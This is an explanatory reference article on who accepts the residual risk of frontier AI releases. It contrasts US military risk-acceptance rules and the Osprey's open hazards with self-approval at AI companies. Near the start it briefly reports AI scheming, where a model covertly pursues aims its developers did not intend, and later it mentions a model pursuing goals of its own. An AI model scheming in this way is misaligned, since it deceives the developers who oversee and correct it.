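# The absence of an external approving authority for frontier AI releases

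## What it means to accept the remaining risk of a release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test these models and add safeguards before releasing them. These measures reduce the risk of misuse or malfunction but do not eliminate it, so releasing a model means deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the US military, a named official must accept the remaining risk in writing before a hazardous system goes into use. With frontier models, the company that built the model usually makes this decision alone, even when government institutes have tested the model beforehand. Readers therefore need to check whether anyone outside the company accepted the remaining risk of a particular release and, if so, who.

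### Basic terms

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place. The term comes from safety engineering. The US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) limits it to accidents, defining it as the mishap risk that remains once every mitigation technique is in use or exhausted. In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's AI guidance, residual risk is "risk remaining after risk treatment", and it falls directly on end users and on affected individuals and communities.

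*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example from AI. OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains after training may be residual risk that the developer accepts.

The Department of Defense dropped the words "residual risk" when it revised its standard in 2012. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the new edition, Gill (2012) linked the change to the rule that acceptance must come before exposure. Officials should accept the risk of a system as it stands when it enters service, which may be higher than the level the programme hopes to reach later. The same reasoning applies to an AI model, because a misuse filter that the company plans to switch on next month does not protect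 the people who use the model today.

Risk acceptance is a decision to allow the residual risk, made by someone entitled to make it. Under the US military definition that Gill gives, acceptable risk is whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition is almost circular, which is useful because it shows that measurement alone doesn't make a risk acceptable and that people have to choose a limit and apply it.

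In frontier AI, the same company generally sets the limit on acceptable risk and decides whether a release meets it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an organisation normally compares its risk estimates with criteria it set earlier, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, assesses again, and goes ahead once the result meets the criteria. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as their criteria. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, that trigger further safeguards or block a release. Each company applies its thresholds in its own way. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. NIST's guidance doesn't set a limit and refers instead to an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives,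 although NIST says that much of the residual risk falls on other people.

The term "frontier" has no fixed boundary. Feakins and colleagues use a definition that covers models which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the category changes as the technology advances. Each law also sets its own threshold.

Release means making a model available outside the developer, whether to a few partners or to the public. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model, including testing, before or without release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about how they release products. Internal use can also put outsiders at risk, for instance if a model under test can reach the internet. Approval required only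 at release may therefore come too late for some of the people it is supposed to protect.

### Producer, tester, acceptor and person exposed

A release involves four roles. The producer builds the model. The tester measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The acceptor decides whether the release may go ahead despite the remaining risk. The person exposed, who may be a customer or someone who has never used the model, suffers the harm if that decision turns out badly.

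AI companies commonly act as producer, tester and acceptor at once. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineering calls the acceptor the "risk owner" or duty holder, who must either accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. They find this role only implicit in AI developers' safety policies and in their system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and hazards. Readers of a system card can often tell that the company accepted a risk, but not which person accepted it.

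An external acceptor is a person or body outside the developer with legal power to accept or refuse the residual risk before people are exposed to it. The acceptor need not be neutral. For example, a military official who accepts the risk of a contractor's aircraft works for the department that wants the aircraft.

Three public bodies come up most often as candidates for an external approving authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, according to SSTI, a US organisation that follows innovation policy. NIST now uses a third name on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the abbreviation CAISI remains in use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February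 2025, describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models.

### The five questions

The following test for an external acceptor is original to this reference and draws on the requirements for formal risk acceptance in US military system safety.

1. Power: can an outsider lawfully forbid the release before anyone is exposed?
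2. Statement: does that outsider receive a written account of the residual risk?
3. Decision: must the outsider say yes, so that silence is not consent?
4. Answerability: does the record name the decider, and is that person accountable afterwards?
5. Voice: must those exposed, or someone acting for them, agree?

The Power and Decision questions matter most. Nobody outside the company accepted the risk if no outsider could have forbidden the release, or if an outsider could have forbidden it but did not have to decide and stayed silent. If the answer to Statement, Answerability or Voice is "no", an outsider may still have accepted the risk, but one who decides with little information, escapes blame or ignores the people at risk.

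MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, prohibits exposing people, equipment or the environment to a system's known risks until the appropriate authority has accepted them. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing, reproduces the passage. The timing gives the authority its power, since a refusal can still prevent the harm. Gill adds that the authority may refuse even when the users' representative is content to go ahead.

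Power has to be legal power. In May 2026, before the federal actions of that summer, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, asked whether the US president could compel AI companies to submit their models for vetting. They found the legal basis unclear. The most likely basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct contracts and gather information for national defence, but they thought that forcing a company to disclose a model did not fit neatly within it. They instead proposed a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before release, which could give hospitals or local governments time to fix weak computer systems. This would not change the answer on Power, because a company could decline to take part.

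The Statement question follows from the duty to give the government the system's configuration and the documents supporting each acceptance decision, which the government keeps for the life of the system. The configuration matters because, as Gill explains, an acceptance holds only for a given version of a system used in given conditions. For an AI model, an adequate statement would have to identify the version, its safeguards and the people who will get access. A substantial change to any of these would require a new decision.

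Writing such a statement would be hard. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers tend to judge risks one at a time and often omit, or leave implicit, how those risks add up. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. An external acceptor would face the same difficulty the company already faces each time it releases a model.

The Department of Defense wrote in 2000 that the authority deciding whether to accept a risk must "formally acknowledge and document acceptance". Forbes (2015), in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, a US Air Force briefing on environmental, safety and health risks, describes an exception in which silence counts as consent. When engineers discovered a new high risk in equipment already in service, applying the rule strictly would have meant grounding a whole fleet until a senior official signed. The Air Force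 therefore let the programme manager notify that official and the users' commander within 24 hours. The notice creates an interim acceptance, typically for several days, unless one of the two objects, and a fuller request must follow before the period ends. The justification depends on the equipment already being in use, so it does not extend to a model that nobody outside the company relies on yet, because its release can wait for an answer.

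Answerability has a close civilian parallel in the rules for federal computer systems. The authorisation step in NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) is meant to provide accountability by requiring a senior official to decide whether the security and privacy risk is acceptable, and then approve or deny the system's operation. NIST's glossary describes an *authorizing official* as someone with authority to "formally assume responsibility" for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. The official takes personal responsibility for the risk as a duty of office, rather than only giving an opinion about it.

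The military gives users a voice by requiring their representative to agree formally before anyone accepts a risk in the two highest of its four categories. The representative holds a rank equal to the acceptor's. Forbes explains that operators and maintainers will face the danger, while the officials who buy the system will not, so users must be able to prevent an acceptance they find intolerable.

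The hardest requirement to carry over to AI is consent from someone who represents the people at risk. A military system has a definable group of users with a commander who can speak for them. A frontier model may harm people who never chose to use it, and no existing office obviously represents them all. A legislature or regulator might claim to, but its approval would be a weaker form of consent than a commander's signature on behalf of a known unit.

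### Four weaker powers

Several arrangements give outsiders some influence over a release and are easy to mistake for acceptance.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), drawing on NIST guidance, recommends that developers record which residual risks they have accepted or transferred, and disclose residual risks to the businesses that build on their models. Disclosure helps those businesses decide whether to buy, but it gives them no say over whether the model goes on sale to everyone else. Bystanders who read the same document can only complain.

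Government testing before release causes the most confusion, because the testing body appears to have cleared the model. According to techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, the UK AI Safety Institute did not intend its evaluations as stamps for a "safe" or "unsafe" system, and developers still decided whether to release. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* likewise reported that the results do not formally label systems safe or unsafe. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes its access to companies as a means to "support their safety-related decisions", which leaves the decisions with the companies. Business customers can still misread the testing as reassurance, and Raconteur, a business publication, advised them to continue their own checks.

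NIST (2026) said in May that CAISI's agreements with developers support "voluntary product improvements", and that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Removing safeguards is a sensible way to find out what a model can do. But the remaining risk of a release also depends on the safeguards, so a finding about the model without them is only part of what someone would need to know before accepting that risk.

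Unlike acceptance, a power to stop a product later takes effect only after people have been exposed to the risk. A regulator who orders a model off the market may limit the damage, but if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), copies will survive any order. Governments sometimes intervene, as the US government did in its June 2026 order against Anthropic, but intervening in one case does not amount to a decision about the models they leave alone. Under the military standard, which combines both powers, officials must accept the risk before use, and again if experience shows it to be higher than they thought.

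The prospect of a fine or a lawsuit may persuade a company to accept less risk, which is a benefit. But the company still decides how much risk to accept, and a court reviews that decision only after someone has been hurt or a rule has been broken.

### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield has built a frontier model that could help a user make a dangerous pathogen. Larkfield adds a filter to block requests for that kind of help, and its own safety policy allows a release if the filter misses fewer than 1 in 100. Two government institutes and a private laboratory test the filter, and each finds that it misses about 1 in 200. The model also passes every other test they run. Larkfield sends all three a summary of the remaining risk, its chief executive approves the release, and the model goes on sale the following week.

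The testers did their work well, and their results are good. But if people send 10,000 such requests a month and the filter performs as it did in the tests, about 50 will get through. Someone had to decide that this was tolerable, and Larkfield made that decision alone.

Larkfield's release does not meet the Power criterion, because the testing was voluntary and the company could have released the model over the institutes' objections. It meets, or nearly meets, the Statement criterion, since the institutes received a written summary. It fails the Decision criterion because none of them had to reply. The testers answer for the accuracy of their measurements and the chief executive answers for the release, so no outsider is answerable for the risk. Nobody represented the people whom a pathogen might infect.

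In a second version of this case, the only change is a law that forbids the sale until a named public official has read the summary and signed an acceptance. The filter still misses 1 in 200, and 50 requests still get through each month. If the official signs, the release has an external acceptor, and the public knows whom to ask why 50 was low enough.

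## How the US military accepts the risk of a system

The US Department of Defense, also known since 2025 as the Department of War, follows a process much like the one in the second Larkfield example, where the law required a named official to sign first. Engineers rate the remaining risk of an aircraft, vehicle or weapon under a safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and a separate instruction lists the officials who may accept each level of risk. The arrangement is at least two decades old. In a briefing from NDIA (2005), a defence industry association, one rank of official accepts High risks, the next rank down accepts Serious risks, and the programme manager accepts lesser risks.

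### From hazard to acceptance

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), sets out eight steps. In the first, the programme manager and the contractor write down how they will handle hazards, including who will accept the risks and how the users will give their agreement. The programme manager is the government official responsible for developing, producing and supporting the system. The manager and contractor also set up a hazard tracking system, which records every hazard, its ratings, the chosen safeguards, the evidence that they work and each acceptance of risk. Both can consult it, and the government keeps rights to the data.

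Engineers then look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap, meaning unintentional death, injury, illness or damage. They examine the hardware and software, how people operate the system and the environment it will work in, and they draw on accident records from similar equipment. They must consider harm to the public as well as to crews. Because a mishap is unintentional by definition, the method doesn't cover someone who deliberately uses the system to cause harm. This limits its use as a model for frontier AI, where misuse is a large part of the risk.

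The third step is to rate each hazard's severity and probability. A catastrophic hazard (category 1) could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical hazard (2) could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal hazard (3) could make someone miss a day of work or destroy $100,000 of property, and anything smaller is negligible (4). Because the scale has no category above a single death, a hazard that could kill one mechanic gets the same severity rating as one that could kill thousands, unless the programme obtains formal approval for its own definitions.

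Probability runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable), with F for a hazard that no longer exists. Engineers should use measured failure rates if they have them. Otherwise they pick the level whose description fits best. Occasional, for example, is described as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item." Improbable generally means a probability of less than one in a million. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a hazard to F, because they don't remove it.

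In the fourth step the engineers list possible safeguards in a fixed order of preference:

1. choose a design or material that removes the hazard;
2. change the design to make the mishap rarer or less severe;
3. add an engineered feature that interrupts the mishap;
4. add a warning device;
5. rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone. In the fifth step, they weigh each option's effectiveness against its cost and feasibility, then put the chosen safeguards in place. In the sixth, they use analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection to check that the safeguards work. The engineers can then rate the hazard again.

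Acceptance is the seventh step, and it applies to the risk as rated at that time. One system may need several acceptances, because flight-testing an aircraft and fielding it (placing it in operational use) expose different people to different versions of it. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be one decision before internal use and another before release.

The eighth step lasts for the rest of the system's life. Accident reports and user complaints may reveal a new hazard, or show that engineers underestimated the risk of a known one. An official must then accept the revised risk.

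### The risk matrix and its signatories

Engineers use a matrix to combine the two ratings into a risk level. The version below omits level F, because an eliminated hazard leaves no risk to accept.

| Severity | A, frequent | B, probable | C, occasional | D, remote | E, improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2, critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
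| 3, marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4, negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A risk's level determines who may accept it. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.88, *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), sets the current rule. High risks go either to the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a military department or defence agency, or to the Defense Acquisition Executive, who holds the equivalent post for the whole department. Serious risks go to an official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. The programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks.

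For High and Serious risks, the user representative must formally agree before the official accepts the risk. When a system enters service, this representative is a command or agency that speaks for the future users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and surroundings at risk. In joint programmes, which serve more than one military service, the power to accept risk stays within the service or agency that leads the programme.

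A hypothetical hazard shows how the responsibility for signing moves from one official to another. Suppose a fuel line in a new transport aircraft runs beside a bundle of electrical wires. If the insulation wears through, a spark could start a fire in flight and kill the crew, so the severity is catastrophic. The engineers first judge that this is likely to happen at some point in an aircraft's life, so they rate its probability as occasional. They then fit a protective sleeve, and tests show that wear is now unlikely but still possible, which lowers the rating to remote. Finally, they move the fuel line to the other side of a metal wall, so that only a rare double failure could cause the fire.

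| Design | Rating | Risk level | Who accepts | Formal user concurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1C, occasional | High | Component acquisition executive | Required |
| Protective sleeve | 1D, remote | Serious | Programme executive officer level | Required |
| Fuel line moved | 1E, improbable | Medium | Programme manager | Not required |

The fire would kill the crew in all three cases. Only the estimate of how often it would happen changed, and that was enough to move the decision down two ranks and end the need for the users' formal agreement. A programme manager who wants to avoid asking a superior for a signature has a reason to hope for a low estimate, and the engineers who produce it work for that manager. The evidence required in the tracking system is a check on this incentive, but a weaker one for new technology, which has little accident history.

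The standard describes a remote mishap as unlikely but possible for a single aircraft, and as "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur" across a fleet. An official who accepts a catastrophic hazard at this level accepts that a fatal accident may well happen somewhere in the fleet.

### Who holds these powers after the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E refers readers to Instruction 5000.02 for the list of acceptance authorities. An amended edition, which GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists as the most current, refers more broadly to the 5000 series of instructions, which includes Instruction 5000.88. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, an official list with entries as late as 28 August 2026, shows no amendment to Instruction 5000.88 since November 2020. The ranks are older than that instruction, since an NDIA briefing (2014) quotes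 the same three from an interim instruction of 2013.

The job titles have changed more than the rule. On 7 November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a memorandum that turned the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System, according to *From DAS to WAS* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Covington. The memorandum ordered the department to reorganise its programme executive offices under new officials called portfolio acquisition executives, GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes* reports. The Army named its first six portfolio acquisition executives that month, according to its *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster* (2025). The Air Force gave all its programme executive officers the new title from 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from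 Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*.

Instruction 5000.88 refers to officials at "program executive officer-level", so it can cover the new portfolio acquisition executives without amendment. In the Air Force, one of these executives now probably accepts Serious risks. Hegseth described a direct line of authority from the programme manager to this executive, whom he called "the single accountable official" (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*).

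It is harder to tell who accepts the risk of a drone. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth created a direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems in the summer of 2026. The new office takes authority away from the military services, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*. Instruction 5000.88 predates the office and doesn't mention it, so anyone trying to find out who accepted a High risk on a new drone would also have to check the memorandum that created the office.

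The reforms also left a gap in the definition of the user representative. MIL-STD-882E defines the role through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process through which the services agreed on what equipment they needed. The department replaced that process on 15 January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Instruction 5000.88 still requires users to concur, but the standard's method of choosing their representative refers to a process that no longer exists.

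Officials who accept risks now also face stronger pressure over deadlines. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the reform plan includes penalties for acquisition officials and contractors who deliver late. An official choosing between a six-month redesign and accepting the risk therefore has a personal reason to accept it. But the same reforms could make hazards easier to fix. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises portfolio acquisition executives the authority to move money and quickly adjust a system's features, and an executive could use that authority to pay for a safer part. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

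### Commanders and operational risk

Acceptance under MIL-STD-882E covers hazards that belong to the system, such as a fuel line beside a wire. It allows an aircraft to enter service but doesn't require anyone to fly it. A commander who sends a tired crew out at night in bad weather makes a separate decision about operational risk, which depends on the mission, the conditions and the people available. The commander can keep an aircraft on the ground even after an acquisition official has accepted its hazards, but Instruction 5000.88 gives commanders no power to accept those hazards in the official's place.

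Commanders remain responsible for how they use the systems supplied through the acquisition process. For weapons with autonomous functions, department policy requires those who authorise, direct or carry out their use to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a software vendor's extract of the policy, reproduces the passage. Rather like a commander, a business that buys access to an AI model decides whether and how to use it but has no say in whether it goes on sale.

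### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Some weapons need a further approval because they can act without a person. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive replaced a 2012 policy of the same name, and its stated aims include reducing the probability and consequences of failures in these weapons.

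Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, according to DoD ManTech, a department website. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve the weapon at each stage. These officials are further from the programme than its manager, and the first review comes early enough to stop a design before the department has spent much on it. MIL-STD-882E still applies to the weapon's ordinary hazards.

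The directive is less strict than people often suppose. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". That version also exempted some systems from review, including cyber weapons. A defence official described the 2023 text as "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version still lets the department waive the senior reviews in some cases and leaves key terms ambiguous. Someone still decides whether to grant a waiver, but a system that receives one avoids the scrutiny the reviews are meant to provide.

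Human Rights Watch adds that the directive is valid for up to ten years, so it will lapse in January 2033 unless the department replaces it. The directive applies to weapons, so a company does not need this approval to release a general-purpose AI model to the public.

### Urgent fielding

Troops sometimes need equipment sooner than the ordinary process can supply it. Instruction 5000.81, in effect since the end of 2019, governs these purchases, and the Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) supplements it. A programme on this route may shorten its testing and send units equipment with known deficiencies, including safety deficiencies. The official with authority over the programme still decides, after consulting the users, which deficiencies to fix first and which risks to accept, but does so with less evidence than usual.

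Counter-drone weapons are a recent example of this kind of hurry, although they are a whole class of equipment and not a single purchase. On 2 October 2026, after a surge of unauthorised drones over US bases, the department announced a memorandum to speed up approvals in a release titled *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). Under the memorandum, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions. They may grant interim or conditional approval when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

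MIL-STD-882E requires a record when an official accepts a risk, but the counter-drone memorandum also requires an official who refuses approval to explain why in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the department's work against drones. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), a corrected version of 5 November instructs officials to log each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

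There is a reasonable case for the new rule, since a base without defences is also in danger, and an official who only has to justify approvals may refuse too often. But the rule favours approval, because a refusal now brings paperwork and attention from superiors. If an official has not acted after 30 days, the person who asked notifies the office of the secretary of war, but the weapon remains unapproved until there is an answer. In this respect the order is stricter than the Air Force's interim acceptance for equipment already in service.

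### Open risks on the V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off and lands like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy operate it through a joint programme. Two government reviews of its safety appeared in December 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Osprey Aircraft*. The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which buys and maintains naval aircraft, published the other review, which it had begun in September 2023.

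Breaking Defense (2025) reported that GAO found the programme had closed 45 of its risk assessments but had not fully responded to 34 known risks of failure in airframe and engine components. Of these assessments, 28 concerned unresolved Serious and Medium risks. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been open for six to 14 years.

NAVAIR counted risks by severity and found 28 unresolved catastrophic ones on the Osprey, more than on any other Navy helicopter or tiltrotor and second only to the F-35 among all Navy aircraft, according to Defense One (2025). These risks were more than ten years old on average, compared with six years for those on other Navy aircraft, Newsday reported. A catastrophic hazard counts as Serious if engineers rate its likelihood as remote and as Medium if they rate it as improbable. The two reviews may therefore cover many of the same hazards, although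 the matching totals don't prove it.

Some of the hazards later killed people. NAVAIR examined 12 mishaps and concluded that in five of them the catastrophic outcome came from material risks that the programme office had already recorded in its database but had not dealt with in time. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed near the Japanese island of Yakushima after a gearbox failed, killing eight people. Engineering reports indicated that a gear had probably cracked at an inclusion, a flaw in the metal. The Air Current, an aviation publication, reported that NAVAIR had known about inclusions for more than a decade, citing risk assessments that the Navy had not made public.

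Accidents also became more frequent. GAO testified to Congress that serious accident rates in the Marine Corps and Air Force in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 were between 36% and 88% higher than each service's average for the previous eight years. The Navy's own version had no serious accidents from its entry into service in fiscal year 2021 through 2024. These fleets are small, so a few crashes can change the rates a lot. The increase alone doesn't show that the old hazards caused it, and NAVAIR's finding about the five mishaps is stronger evidence.

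Under MIL-STD-882E, an official should have accepted each of the known risks before crews flew with it, and an assessment can stay open after the official has signed. GAO attributes the long delays mostly to money and coordination. Permanent repairs required many years of expensive engineering, and the services, whose fleets differ greatly in size, had to agree on priorities. The standard does little to speed up repairs. Officials must accept a risk again if new information changes its rating, but the acceptance clause sets no expiry date for an unchanged acceptance, so one meant to cover a short wait for a new part can remain in force for ten years.

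Accepting each hazard separately also hides the total risk. An official may reasonably accept one remote chance of a fatal accident, but an aircraft with 28 such hazards is much more dangerous than any one form shows. NAVAIR warned in its review that "risks continue to accumulate", as quoted in WTOP's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025).

*Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), published by the defence website SLDinfo, disputes GAO's account. It argues that the auditors drew too sharp a line between risks in the aircraft and risks from overworked maintenance crews, cannibalised parts and too little training time. It also notes that the programme accepts some general hazards of flying, such as bird strikes, for the life of the aircraft. This is a fair reason not to treat every old entry as neglect, since no redesign can eliminate bird strikes.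 But it doesn't explain the gearbox, which was a known weakness in a part that engineers could improve.

NAVAIR's review reaffirmed the V-22 Osprey as airworthy under established controls and made 32 recommendations, according to the U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *NAVAIR releases V-22 comprehensive review findings*. The commander of NAVAIR said that the command was strengthening its controls "to establish clear risk thresholds". The aircraft had by then been in service for well over a decade.

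### The five questions applied to military practice

The military passes the Power test because government officials outside the company that builds the system can refuse the risk before anyone is exposed. Their refusal is not fully independent, though, because the government is also the buyer. The contractor wants to deliver the system and can gain some legal protection when the government approves its design, while the officials usually want the system too. The problem is greatest for Medium risks, including catastrophic hazards that engineers rate improbable, because the programme manager who accepts them is also responsible for the programme's cost and schedule.

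The answer on Statement is also yes, since the government gets the documents behind each acceptance. Acquisition reviews and fielding decisions must also address every Serious and High risk. How good the statement is depends on the risk ratings, which urgent programmes may base on little test data. The GAO review also found that Osprey officials had not identified or analysed every safety risk, and an official cannot knowingly accept a risk that was never identified.

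The military's process meets the "Decision" criterion in ordinary cases because the standard requires an official to accept the risk, so the risk is not accepted automatically when a deadline passes. The Air Force's interim acceptance for equipment already in service is a limited exception.

Officials are formally answerable for the risks they accept, but that answerability weakens over time. The tracking system records each acceptance, so an investigator with access can find out who signed, but the public usually can't. The Osprey assessments, for example, are unpublished. A risk that stays open for nine or ten years may well outlast the career of the official who accepted it. The department's acquisition strategy includes a plan to keep programme leaders in their jobs longer.

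Users have a partial voice in risk decisions through their representative. Their voice is weaker for Medium risks, which the programme manager can accept without the representative's formal concurrence.

Civilians near the weapon have no representative in the decision. Engineers have to consider harm to the public when they search for hazards, so a possible crash into a town should affect the severity rating. The counter-drone order makes the lack of a representative more pressing because it speeds up the use of weapons around bases inside the United States. Civilians can appeal to Congress, which sometimes acts. A House subcommittee asked for the review of Osprey accidents, according to GAO, but only after the deaths.

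## Who signs off a release inside an AI company, and what outside auditors add

An AI company usually decides for itself whether a new model's hazards are acceptable, under a safety framework that it wrote and can rewrite, whereas a defence contractor has to wait for a government official to accept the hazards of a new aircraft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish such frameworks, as California's SB 53 now requires of large developers. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors, who will check the companies' safeguards but have no power to refuse a release.

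### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), the company's own specialists assess the risks and write a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.

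Anthropic's Risk Report must analyse the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" for each type of threat, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. A military official receives similar information before signing, but Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. A model released between reports gets its own published analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than models whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For any other release, a reader has to combine the model's system card with a Risk Report that may be older than the model.

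The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that chooses some of the directors, normally hear of the decision after the two executives have made it. But both bodies must approve the report when the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. This is a sensible safeguard, since "others are doing it too" is a tempting excuse. However, the policy also has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret it, so one of the two executives whose power this exception limits presumably has a say in when it applies.

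In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

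That argument is serious, and it also gives reason to doubt that any company can hold itself to a strict limit while it has competitors. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust, but nobody outside the company had to agree to this one.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI explained when it updated its rules in 2025 that the group assesses the residual risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

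OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers many of the same topics for regulators. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation. The new document has a section on the "systemic risk acceptance determination", a phrase that reflects the EU's rules on acceptance criteria. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

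If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. Every six months, it also decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. On paper, this is better than the military practice that let risk assessments on the Osprey stay open for nine years.

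The framework describes tiers of dangerous capability in detail. For example, a model in the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. But the framework gives no figure for how much risk is "acceptable" once the safeguards are in place. It refers instead to "appropriate safety margins", so an outsider cannot check whether a given release met the limit.

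In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. The framework published in May still lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. Anyone tracing a later release would need to find out which group assessed its risk.

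### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gives the decision to a committee. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, developers of a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient. The model can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the argument adequate. The framework lists several internal councils that may review such matters, but it does not include the deciding body's membership or votes.

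The other two companies' arrangements are easier to set side by side.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Internal specialists | Internal safety staff |
| Advises | Colleagues and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts at the company's choice |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI leadership |
| Board's part | Hears afterwards, but must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | A committee oversees the decisions |
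| Where the public can read about residual risk | Risk Reports and system cards | System cards and other launch reports |

### The record for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before version 3.0 of its policy took effect. The earlier version required a written case for any model that crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. The case had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had reduced them.

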